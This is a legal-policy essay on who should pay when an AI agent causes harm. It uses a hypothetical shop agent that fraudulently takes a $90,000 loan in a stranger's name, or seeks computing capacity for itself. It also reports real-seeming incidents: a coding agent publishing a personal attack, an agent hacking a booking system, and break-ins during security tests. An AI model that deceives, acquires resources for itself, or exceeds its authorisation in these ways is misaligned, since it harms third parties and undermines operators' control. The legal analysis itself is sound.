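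The $700 figure is also right only if society loses as much as the lender does. In the stock version, much of the $90,000 has only changed hands, since the shop now has the goods. In the compute version, the agent has used up electricity and computing time to no one's benefit, so much more of the money is a loss to society. On this reasoning, the deterrent matters most in the version where the ordinary rule for employers would probably free the owner from liability.

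### Benefits to outsiders

Now suppose the deployment also brings $1,500 of benefit to people who do not pay for it, perhaps because other businesses learn from how the agent works. The deployment is now worth $800 to society. The deployer receives none of the extra benefit, so under strict liability it still expects to lose $700 and turns the shop down.

| | No benefit to outsiders | $1,500 benefit to outsiders |
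|---|---|---|
| Society's expected result if the deployment goes ahead | −$700 | +$800 |
| Deployer's expected result under negligence | +$2,000 (goes ahead) | +$2,000 (goes ahead) |
| Deployer's expected result under strict liability | −$700 (declines) | −$700 (declines) |
| Deployer's expected result under strict liability, with a subsidy equal to the outside benefit | −$700 (declines) | +$800 (goes ahead) |

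Ramakrishnan makes this a central objection to strict liability for AI. General-purpose technologies are especially likely to benefit people who never pay for them, and strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm without rewarding them for all the good. It can also distort how developers train models. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's information about medication doses to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse such questions, although most people ask them for good reasons. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

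Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward outside benefits. In the example, a $1,500 subsidy leads the deployer to the right decision in both columns. Weil argues that excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not stop the model from refusing too much. A developer that receives the same grant whether or not the model answers still saves money by blocking a risky answer. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no legislature is likely to write one.

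In the example, strict liability gives the wrong result if the outside benefit is more than $700, and negligence gives the wrong result if it is less. So the disagreement is partly about the size of that benefit, which would be very hard to measure. But Ramakrishnan's best examples involve information that is both useful and dangerous, whereas lying to a lender is not useful to anyone the law should protect. A deployer that blocked unapproved loans would give up little of value. This is partly why Ramakrishnan is more open to strict liability for egregious malfunctions. The remaining objection is that deployers would supply fewer shops, since they would have to pay for the frauds that no safeguard stopped.

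Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is also wary of relying on the courts but does not dismiss the idea. *How Should AI Liability Work?* compares those who want more liability for AI to an earlier generation of tort reformers and grants that both "have a point". In a separate 2025 proposal, Ball suggests that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection might not cover the shop case, because the owner asked for a profitable shop and did not misuse the model.

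Another critic, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, argues that norms around AI are too new for existing tort law to work well. Weil (2025) rejects this view in *The Case for AI Liability*. Unsettled norms are a greater problem for negligence than for strict liability, because only negligence needs a standard of reasonable care. But strict liability works partly through prices, and a deployer can't set a sensible price if it has no idea whether its risk is 3% or 0.03%.

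### How dangerous and how common

A legislature could make deployers strictly liable whatever the size of the risk, but a court applying section 20 would need evidence of danger. The question of danger would arise if the agent had ordered chemicals that burned down the lender's office, because that loss is physical. Shavell (2018) defends the danger requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Strict liability can do little to reduce the risk of an activity that is already safe when people take ordinary care.

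There is little evidence about the risk from agents that run shops. The 3% in the example is invented, and the break-ins of 2026 happened mostly in security tests. The incidents do make it foreseeable that a capable agent will sometimes do serious wrong, but section 20 also requires the risk to be highly significant. Weil's argument is stronger for the most capable models, whose developers themselves warn of catastrophe.

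A court could limit strict liability to models with especially dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it could decide which models qualify. A model that can attack a power grid unaided presumably would. It is less clear whether a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too, since defenders also need those abilities. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would end up weighing the risks of releasing the model against its benefits, which is what negligence law already does.

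The requirement that an activity be uncommon may be a bigger obstacle. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, however much harm it does. Driving is the standard example. Shavell reports that courts have also treated running a dam, transporting hazardous substances and putting on fireworks displays as common. A single company's activity can count as common if it is pervasive, as when one firm's gas pipes run under a whole town. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which makes training look uncommon. But a court might decide that a model built into thousands of shops is as pervasive as those gas pipes, and therefore in common usage.

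For AI, Henson would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Henson argues that courts tolerate common risks partly because the public has accepted them, and that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. Henson cites a Pew survey in which only 30% of Americans could identify all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. The argument applies more strongly to the stranger, who had no idea that an agent was involved, than to the shop owner, who chose to use one.

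Shavell would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply, and would drop it for all activities. Whether strict liability would make one firm safer does not depend on how many other firms do the same thing. If one deployment costs society $700, a thousand like it cost $700,000, yet strict liability could apply only to the single deployment because the thousand would be too common. Shavell found no other country with such a requirement and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement of Torts in 1938, who seem to have invented it. English law instead asks whether someone brought a dangerous thing onto their land and it escaped, a test that is no easier to apply to an online loan.

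Unless US courts change the rule, it will probably protect AI companies more as their sales grow. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers, including foreign ones, to build models with dangerous abilities, and thinks it will become steadily harder to call developing such models uncommon.

### Whether the activity is training, deployment or use

Everything above assumes a definition of the activity. Weil means the training and deployment of advanced systems, while Henson means a doctor's use of the software. In the shop case, the definition determines whether the developer, the deployer or the owner is liable.

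Existing law tends to distinguish between making a dangerous thing and doing something dangerous with it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company that shipped it strictly liable, partly because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Henson quotes the decision as saying that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". An Illinois Courts note on jury instructions cites another decision that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, is not an abnormally dangerous activity either. Ramakrishnan finds that courts likewise locate the danger of guns in shooting them rather than selling them.

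By this reasoning, a developer that trains a model and hands it over resembles a maker of dynamite, and whoever sets the agent to work resembles the person who lights the fuse. But many developers run their models on their own servers. When the shop's agent runs this way, the developer's computers produce every step of the loan application, which is closer to blasting than to selling dynamite. Unlike product liability, liability for an activity does not require a sale, so it could also apply to a company that runs agents only for its own tests.

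The risk of dishonest borrowing comes mainly from deployment, and the risk that an agent will seek computing capacity for itself comes mainly from training. Running a shop creates neither risk, which is a reason not to make the shop's owner bear the loss. The owner may also be unable to pay it.

Making the developer liable for everything also has difficulties. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. The developer would be an odd party to blame if a patient then received the wrong diagnosis. However, someone else's carelessness does not usually end strict liability. According to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), people who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity remain liable even if an animal, a force of nature or another person's negligence or recklessness triggers the harm.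 The Restatement leaves open what happens if the other person acted intentionally.

A developer might try to use that opening by calling the agent's fraud intentional. The agent is not a person, so a court could reasonably compare it to the animal. The developer would have a better argument if a human criminal had told the agent to borrow the money through instructions planted on a web page.

### Testing, disclosure and open weights

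Liability may discourage companies from looking for dangers, and Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse. In a negligence case, thorough testing helps a developer show that it took care. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so the test records can only help prove that the model caused the harm.

But a strictly liable company can save money by learning about a danger. Suppose a $500 test would reveal a flaw, and fixing it would cut the risk of the $90,000 loss from 3% to 1%. A strictly liable deployer would save $1,800 on average, so it would want the test. Under negligence, a deployer already careful enough to satisfy a court would save nothing. Strict liability therefore gives companies a reason to test, though not to publish the results.

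The records matter most when the cause of the harm is in doubt. A test report adds little to a lender's case if the agent's logs already show that it applied for the loan. But if a family claims that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, a report that the model sometimes encourages self-harm could decide the case, so the company has much more reason not to commission the testing.

Lawsuits also bring information to light, because claimants search for internal warnings and rushed decisions to prove carelessness. Families suing OpenAI over suicides, for example, have alleged that it cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Claimants who do not have to prove fault have less reason to search, although they may still do so in the hope of punitive damages. Ramakrishnan takes this point seriously but doubts that it is fair to make an injured person with a strong claim pay for an investigation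 that mainly benefits the public.

Strict liability is least suited to openly released models. In Shavell's account, a taxi firm can cover its liability by charging more for each ride, but a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. If 10,000 shops ran agents on a free model, each with a 3% risk of a $90,000 loss, the developer would face $27 million in expected claims with no revenue from any of the shops. It might well decide not to release the weights, and outside researchers then could not study them.

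Ramakrishnan warns that a strictly liable developer might release its models openly because victims find it harder to trace their losses to an open model. The developer could thus save money by choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence, however, a jury might find the open release itself careless.

Weil accepts that liability has limits for open models. The developer of an open model could plausibly be liable if someone used a modified copy to cause harm. But an open release may also help rivals catch up, and a leading company may respond by rushing out a dangerous product. A victim of that product could not realistically sue the developer whose release prompted the rush, so Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

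## Rules for choosing and dividing the payers

Under strict liability, somebody pays for an agent's fraud even if everyone was careful. A legislature would still have to decide who pays, and how to divide the cost if several parties share it. Tort law has several established ways of doing this, which differ in what happens when one party cannot pay or nobody can trace the cause, and in how much incentive they create to prevent future fraud.

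### Dividing a loss

Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a court holds the developer, the deployer and the shop owner equally responsible for the $90,000 loan. Each owes the lender $30,000. If the owner has no money, the lender gets $60,000 and loses the other $30,000.

Joint and several liability lets the lender collect the whole $90,000 from any of the three. If the deployer pays it all, it can claim contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. Because the owner has no money, the deployer and the developer would typically end up paying $45,000 each. Many US states have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s, after complaints that it made defendants who were slightly at fault pay for everyone else.

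Several-only liability is especially risky for a victim when the main wrongdoer is missing, because some states let a jury assign part of the fault to a person who is not in court. If a human manager had taken out the loan and disappeared, a careless deployer could ask the jury to put 80% of the fault on the manager and then pay only 20% of the loss. A court should refuse to assign a share to an AI agent, because the agent is not a person and the lender could never collect that share. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against a person's intentional wrong is also liable for that person's share. A court that did assign fault to an agent could apply the same rule.

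### When nobody can tell who caused it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired in their companion's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. This rule is now called alternative liability.

The lender could use this rule if the developer and the fine-tuner had both been careless but only one of them had made the model dishonest. Both hunters were careless, so the rule would not help if only one of the firms had been. The lender would not need the rule against a deployer that left out loan approvals, because that omission contributed to the loss regardless of who made the model dishonest. Ordinary joint liability could cover it.

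*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) went further. About 200 companies had sold DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer many years later, when they could no longer find out who had made their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court let a claimant sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

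A victim might want market-share liability when an agent ran on a copy of an open model that nobody could identify. But AI models differ much more than DES pills, which all had the same formula, so that a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the same insecure code made some open models misbehave but not others. Dividing losses by market share would make the developers of the more resistant models pay for harm done by the others. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns are not interchangeable in the way the pills were.

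People who act together can also be liable for one another's wrongs. Yao points to section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers anyone who acts under a common design or gives substantial assistance or encouragement to another's breach of duty. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a woman liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary. She was not there, but she had kept the books for his stolen goods business for years and knew it was illegal.

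The parties behind the shop's agent worked together to run a shop, which is lawful. Supplying a model or a payment tool for that purpose is not concerted action in a fraud. A fine-tuner that removed a model's safeguards for a customer it knew was cheating lenders would be much more exposed to a claim of concerted action.

### Who takes precautions

In the earlier three-party example, each party can spend $1,000 to save $1,800 in expected losses, but none will if it bears only a third of the loss. Joint and several liability doesn't change this if everyone can pay, since contribution brings each party's share back to a third. If the owner can't pay, the developer and the deployer bear half each, so a precaution saves either of them only $900. A party has enough reason to act only when neither of the others can pay.

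Negligence law does better if courts can tell who took care, because the only careless party then bears the whole remaining 2% risk, an average loss of $1,800. But a victim gets nothing when everyone was careful. If a further 1% risk remained whatever anyone did, the lender would bear an average loss of $900 under negligence and nothing under strict liability.

A legislature could combine the two by making all three parties jointly and strictly liable to the lender, then letting those who had taken their precautions recover what they paid from those who had not. With the further 1% risk included, a party that was careless while the others were careful would expect to pay $2,700. Taking the precaution would reduce its cost to $1,300, which is the $1,000 precaution plus a third of the unavoidable $900. Firms that hold the records would also argue among themselves about who had been careful,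 after the lender had its money. If the only careless party could not pay, the careful ones would still have to cover its share.

### Channelling

Nuclear law names one payer in advance. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, and victims generally cannot sue the supplier of a faulty part. The operator can recover from the supplier only in narrow circumstances, such as when their contract expressly allows it. The result is similar under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because although victims may in principle sue a supplier, the financial protection that the operator must arrange also covers the supplier.

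Suppose a statute made the deployer alone liable for all agent fraud. The deployer would take its own precaution because it would bear the whole loss. It could also pay the developer and the owner up to $1,800 each to take precautions that cost them $1,000 each. All three parties would take their precautions, provided that each deal cost less than $800 to arrange and the deployer could check that it got what it paid for. The deployer can easily check the owner's precaution if the approval setting is on the deployer's own system. Checking how thoroughly the developer tested the model is much harder, particularly for a small deployer that has to accept the developer's standard terms.

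The choice of payer matters because an owner with only $30,000 would save just $600 by taking a precaution, and would not bother. A developer that runs the model on its own servers might be a good payer, because it can impose conditions on deployers and cut them off, but one that has released the weights has no contract with most of the people using them.

| Rule, if all three parties can pay | Does the lender recover? | Who takes the $1,000 precaution? |
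|---|---|---|
| Strict liability in equal several-only shares | Yes | Nobody |
| Strict joint and several liability with equal contribution | Yes | Nobody |
| Negligence, if courts can see who took care | Only if someone was careless | All three |
| Strict joint and several liability, with careless parties repaying careful ones | Yes | All three, if courts can see who took care |
| Strict liability channelled to the deployer | Yes | The deployer, and the others if it can pay and check them |

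Strict liability can thus compensate the lender in full without leading anyone to take precautions. Whether anyone takes them depends on how the parties divide the cost among themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, channels liability to the developers of the most powerful models. It exempts deployers, cloud hosts, data suppliers and users from liability under the act, but unlike the nuclear conventions, it lets victims sue them under other laws. It covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. It would take more than 11,000 frauds the size of the one in the lender's case to reach that sum in a year, and a court might not count money lost to fraud as property damage.

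### Rhode Island's bill

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill numbered H 8052, comes much closer to the shop case. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". It applies when an AI system causes an injury through conduct, other than defamation, that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.

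That rule applies regardless of whom the agent was trying to serve. The lender would have the same claim whether the agent bought stock or computing capacity, so the bill would remove the scope limit that protects employers. The bill does not define "injuries", and a developer might argue that the word excludes purely financial loss. The lender has a good reply, since the bill covers any intentional tort and the injury in deceit is usually financial.

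Under the bill, a jury would also ask whether a person who did similar things in similar circumstances would have had the mental state that the tort requires, and if so, it would presume that the agent had it too. This goes further than Ayres and Balkin's presumption about intended consequences, because it clearly includes knowledge. For example, a person who had the owner's details and typed a stranger's name would have known that the name was false. The developer could offer logs showing that the agent had confused two records, but it would have to persuade the jury, and it could not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

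The lender would have trouble meeting the next condition. The developer is liable only if the agent's conduct was "neither intended nor a consequence of negligence" on the part of the user or any intermediary that fine-tuned, scaffolded or otherwise modified the system. Scaffolding means building software around a model, as a deployer does. If the deployer could easily have required approval for loans and did not, it was probably negligent, and the developer would owe nothing under the bill, however badly it had trained the model.

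A careless fine-tuner could free the developer from strict liability in the same way. Suppose the fine-tuner trained the model on examples of sharp practice, ran no tests and has since gone bankrupt. The lender would lose its strict liability claim against a rich developer and have only a negligence claim against a company that can't pay. Even a solvent fine-tuner might escape liability, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss.

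The condition sensibly aims to give everyone involved a reason to take care, by making careless users and intermediaries pay for the harm they cause and the developer pay for the rest. But that works only if the careless ones do pay. The lender could argue that a deployer with no duty to prevent financial loss cannot have been legally negligent, so the condition is met and the developer is liable. A court might accept this, or it might read "negligence" as ordinary carelessness, in which case the lender would recover nothing.

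The bill's definition of "developer" adds to the problem because it includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model. A fine-tuner is therefore both a developer, which is strictly liable, and an intermediary, whose negligence relieves developers of strict liability. Read literally, the bill makes a careful fine-tuner strictly liable but lets a negligent one avoid strict liability by citing its own negligence. A court would probably try to avoid that result. If the fine-tuner was careful, both it and the original developer seem to be liable, and the bill has no rule for dividing the loss between them.

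A developer would also have two defences. It could show that the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Or it could show a "capabilities failure", in which the system did its job worse than the user expected, for example by failing to find the cheapest supplier, but did nothing that would be a tort or crime for a human. Neither defence excuses fraud, because a human bookkeeper who fraudulently borrowed in a stranger's name would breach the standard of care and commit a crime.

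In other cases victims could end up worse off than they are now, because the defences also bar claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a developer sees an agent make dangerous orders in tests and releases it anyway. The agent then orders chemicals that a careful human manager would have thought safe, and they burn down the office next door. The neighbour might have a good negligence claim today, but the first defence could defeat it.

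The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), H 5224, an earlier version of H 8052, limited both defences to strict liability. It also protected only people who were not users of the system, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and versions of those models. A fine-tuner generally counted as a developer only after spending more than $10 million. H 8052 dropped these limits but still uses the term "covered model" in places, though it no longer defines it.

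The change to the condition about users and intermediaries is an improvement. Under the 2025 text, the developer was not liable if any user or intermediary could reasonably have anticipated the agent's conduct, even if they had acted carefully. Every published incident of AI misconduct would have narrowed the developer's liability by making such conduct easier to anticipate.

### Objections to the bill

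H 8052 went to the House Judiciary Committee, and it is unclear whether the committee voted on it. TechNet (2026), a network of technology companies, asked the committee to hold the bill, arguing that strict liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". This is wrong as a general claim, because a developer that has to pay for every fraud saves money by preventing some. The claim is closer to the truth when several parties share the loss, so that each would receive only part of the saving.

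TechNet's objection about open models was stronger. A developer that gave a model away could be strictly liable for what a stranger's agent did with it, so long as the stranger had not been negligent. The definition of developer would also cover a student who fine-tuned a small model at home. TechNet also objected to the mental-state presumption, arguing that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose. But the presumption depends on what a person would have meant by the same actions, and a legislature can adopt that test without deciding whether AI systems have mental states.

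TechNet raised an objection that is harder to answer, that no human standard of care exists for many of the things a general-purpose model can do. There is none for monitoring millions of transactions at once, for example, because no human has ever done it, though there is one for bookkeeping. TechNet also said that tracing an injury to a particular development decision would be exceptionally difficult. The bill would not require that, since the claimant has to connect the injury only to what the system did.

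The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that whoever controls a step in developing an AI system should be responsible for that step. It pointed out that developers often cannot see how deployers use their models, while deployers can monitor and log that use. This is a fair argument for making deployers pay for missing approval steps, but H 8052 already releases the developer when a deployer's negligence causes the harm. The argument also doesn't address cases where each step is safe but the combination is dangerous. The coalition described the bill as covering only harm to non-users, but that limit was only in the 2025 version. The Rhode Island Bankers Association signed the coalition's letter, although a defrauded lender is the sort of victim the bill might help.

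### The product liability model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026) has much fuller rules for dividing a loss. It classifies the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such a change, so the developer would usually remain liable in the case of the bankrupt fine-tuner.

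Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm are jointly and severally liable if the model was defective. However, each is liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was such a cause, and a court could read this to mean that each pays only its own share, which would make the liability several-only. Among themselves, the defendants divide the loss according to how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, what each knew about the model's risks, and how close each was to the harm. These factors only partly reward care, because a party that had taken every sensible precaution might still owe something for being last in the chain.

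The bill cancels contracts that require others to reimburse a frontier developer, so a developer could not use its standard terms to pass its losses to the shop owner, as in the earlier example. It does not cancel a promise to reimburse a deployer that is not also a frontier developer. The shop owner is a "deployer" because the definition includes anyone who uses a model for their own purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a short summary of the bill, states that liability falls only on frontier developers but then lists deployers among those who can be jointly liable, so a small shop would be safer assuming that it can be liable.

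Still, the lender would probably get nothing under this bill, because it relies on each state's existing product liability law and does not lift the usual exclusion of purely financial loss. The neighbour whose office burned down would benefit much more.

### Federal proposals

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law can keep AI safe without new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In the same article, Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents address whether the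 developer or the business using the agent should pay. Legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. If courts don't impose it, a legislature would have to.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is the proposal closest to Rhode Island's. Representative Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both of the shop's victims are third parties, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act is also meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

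A narrower bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc says the developers' liability would depend on whether they put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which makes it resemble negligence. The bill would suit the victims of the 2026 break-ins, but it might not cover an agent that lied on a public loan form, because that is not obviously hacking.

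The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, contains a rule that H 8052 could use. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's alert, explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. The deployer therefore remains a fallback if the developer is not. If Rhode Island released developers only when the careless fine-tuner could pay, the lender would not lose its claim because the fine-tuner went bankrupt.

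Federal law could also displace state bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. This would help the lender only if the duty covered financial loss and victims could sue for its breach. None of these proposals had become law when Axios surveyed the field in the autumn. Axios described the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specific to AI.

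### Evidence for dividing the loss

Any rule that divides a loss by contribution or care needs evidence about both. Mukherjee and Chang propose the Operational Agency Graph, which maps how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another before the harm. A court would also examine how each AI system pursued goals and predicted consequences, and what safeguards it had. These stand in for intent, foresight and the standard of care, and are meant to help the court trace the system's conduct to the human choices behind it.

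In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a group of smaller agents that copy large amounts of protected material. A graph would be useful in that case, or if the shop's agent had hired a finance agent from another company, because each side would have to state what each agent passed to the others.

The causal graph would be less useful for setting percentages. Suppose the loan needed a dishonest model, fine-tuning that made it unusually persistent, and a payment tool with no approval step. The graph would show three necessary causes, but not whether to divide liability equally or according to who could have prevented the fraud most cheaply. A court would have to settle that on other grounds. Each arrow also needs its own proof, and opposing lawyers would no doubt draw different graphs.

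Yao relies mainly on the interaction log and would assess each stage of it separately. In one reported case from February 2026, an autonomous coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had given it broad freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, and had not read the post before publication. The log in such a case could show what the operator had authorised and where the agent exceeded that authority.

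Logs are good evidence for separating a user's choices from the agent's. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If the log contained only the request for a place, it would help the user considerably. But it would not show whether the original training or later fine-tuning had made the agent willing to hack, because both happened before the log began.

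To tell whether the developer or the fine-tuner was responsible, a court would need to rerun the agent's decision on both the original and the fine-tuned model. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep behaviour logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and would let courts draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. But it does not expressly require developers to keep the old model, and it puts no similar duty on fine-tuners or deployers. If a fine-tuner deleted its version after the fraud, the developer might be unable to prove that the fine-tuning was to blame, even if its own records were complete.

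## Insurance, funds and the solvency of those held liable

Even if a court orders someone to pay the lender the $90,000, the lender still has to collect it. Shifting liability from an agent with no assets to a person or company helps only if that person or company can pay.

### One loss or 10,000

The table compares four possible defendants. The last column assumes that one flaw leads the agents of 10,000 shops to commit the same fraud, and that the victims lose $900 million in total. The assets of the owner and the fine-tuner are invented. The developer's $131 billion is what Anthropic had on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

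| Defendant | One $90,000 loss | 10,000 such losses |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner with $30,000 | Pays a third | Each victim gets a third from a different owner |
| Fine-tuner with $500,000 | Pays in full | Pays $50 per victim |
| Anonymous releaser of open weights | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Developer with $131 billion | Pays in full | Pays in full |

The fine-tuner's victims might not get even $50, because a bankrupt company's secured creditors, such as a bank with a claim on its equipment, are usually paid first. The anonymous releaser may be rich, but the lender can't collect without knowing who they are.

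An individual shop owner might still owe the money after going bankrupt. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that bankruptcy did not free a woman from a debt arising from her business partner's fraud, even though she had not known about the fraud. A lender could argue that the same rule applies to an owner who is liable for an AI agent's fraud. If that argument succeeded, the lender would have a claim on the owner's future earnings, but this would be harsh on an owner who had done nothing dishonest.

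### Ways to secure payment

Legislatures and firms can arrange for the money before any fraud happens.

| Arrangement | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Who monitors the risk | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary liability insurance | Whoever chooses to buy it | The policyholder's liability | The insurer | Good if safeguards lower the premium, but people with little to lose may not buy it |
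| Compulsory liability insurance | Everyone who runs agents | The policyholder's liability | The insurer, while a regulator checks that firms have cover | As above, but it reaches people with few assets |
| Minimum capital | The firm itself | A judgment against the firm | A regulator, which checks the firm's accounts | The firm has more to lose, but small firms may have to close |
| Bond | The firm pays a fee to a guarantor | The firm's failure to pay a valid claim | The guarantor | Strong, because the firm must repay the guarantor |
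| Industry pool | All member firms | A loss too large for one member | The members | Weaker, because others share each firm's losses |
| No-fault fund | Firms, through a levy, or taxpayers | Proof of a harm that the fund covers | The fund's administrator | Weak, unless firms with worse records pay more |

People with too little money to compensate their victims have the least reason to buy liability insurance. In the earlier example, the shop faced a 6% risk of the $90,000 loss without the approval service, so full insurance would cost at least $5,400, the average loss. An owner with only $30,000 to lose would lose an average of $1,800 without insurance, so buying it makes no financial sense. Weil and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and suggest that governments might accept other proof that a developer can pay.

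Compulsory insurance can also restore the incentive to take care. If the insurer charges $5,400 without the approval service and $1,800 with it, the owner saves $3,600 in premiums by spending $2,000 on the service. But if the insurer can't tell who uses the service, it has to charge everyone the same, and the owner has no reason to pay for the service, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory cover also lets insurers decide who may run an agent, since a shop that no insurer will accept can't run one.

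A bond leaves the final cost with the firm that buys it. Many US states require car dealers to have one. If a dealer cheats a customer and doesn't compensate them, the guarantor pays the customer up to the bond's limit and then seeks the money from the dealer. A guarantor would probably demand collateral from a small fine-tuner, which might not have any.

Members of an insurance pool have a reason to watch one another. The operators of US nuclear reactors must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers could try something similar, although they would have to show their safety tests to direct competitors.

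Of these arrangements, only a no-fault fund could easily help when an anonymous person released the model. The fund could be financed by a levy on rented computing capacity, which many users of open models need. In the version of the case where the agent spends the lender's money on computing capacity, some of that money would go to the fund through the levy.

### Insurance for AI in 2025 and 2026

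Until recently, most business insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to hacking twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

Insurers worry particularly about one error producing many claims. Suppose 10,000 insured shops each have a 2% risk of the $90,000 loss. If the risks are independent, about 200 agents will commit fraud, and the total will usually be close to $18 million. But if all the shops use the same model, there might be a 98% chance of no fraud and a 2% chance that every agent commits it. The average loss is still $18 million, but an insurer that has collected only that much would owe $900 million if the fraud happened. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker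 Aon, quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, said insurers can't afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", a definition that would include the shop's agent.

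These exclusions make little difference to the lender, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss anyway. They matter more to the neighbour whose office burned down in the earlier example, because the owner's policy might otherwise have paid for the building. With the exclusion, the neighbour has to rely on the owner's own money.

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of the exclusion in force and no replacement from an admitted (state-licensed) insurer. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers still don't mention AI. A policy that doesn't mention AI may help the policyholder, but it can also lead to a long dispute over whether it applies.

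The lender's claim is more likely to involve professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, which often pays for financial losses. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion for such policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The exclusion extends to AI use by anyone, including people unconnected to the policyholder. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that sweeping exclusions are also appearing in crime policies, which businesses buy to protect against theft and fraud. A lender whose own crime policy has wording like Berkley's could have no cover for fraud by a stranger's AI agent.

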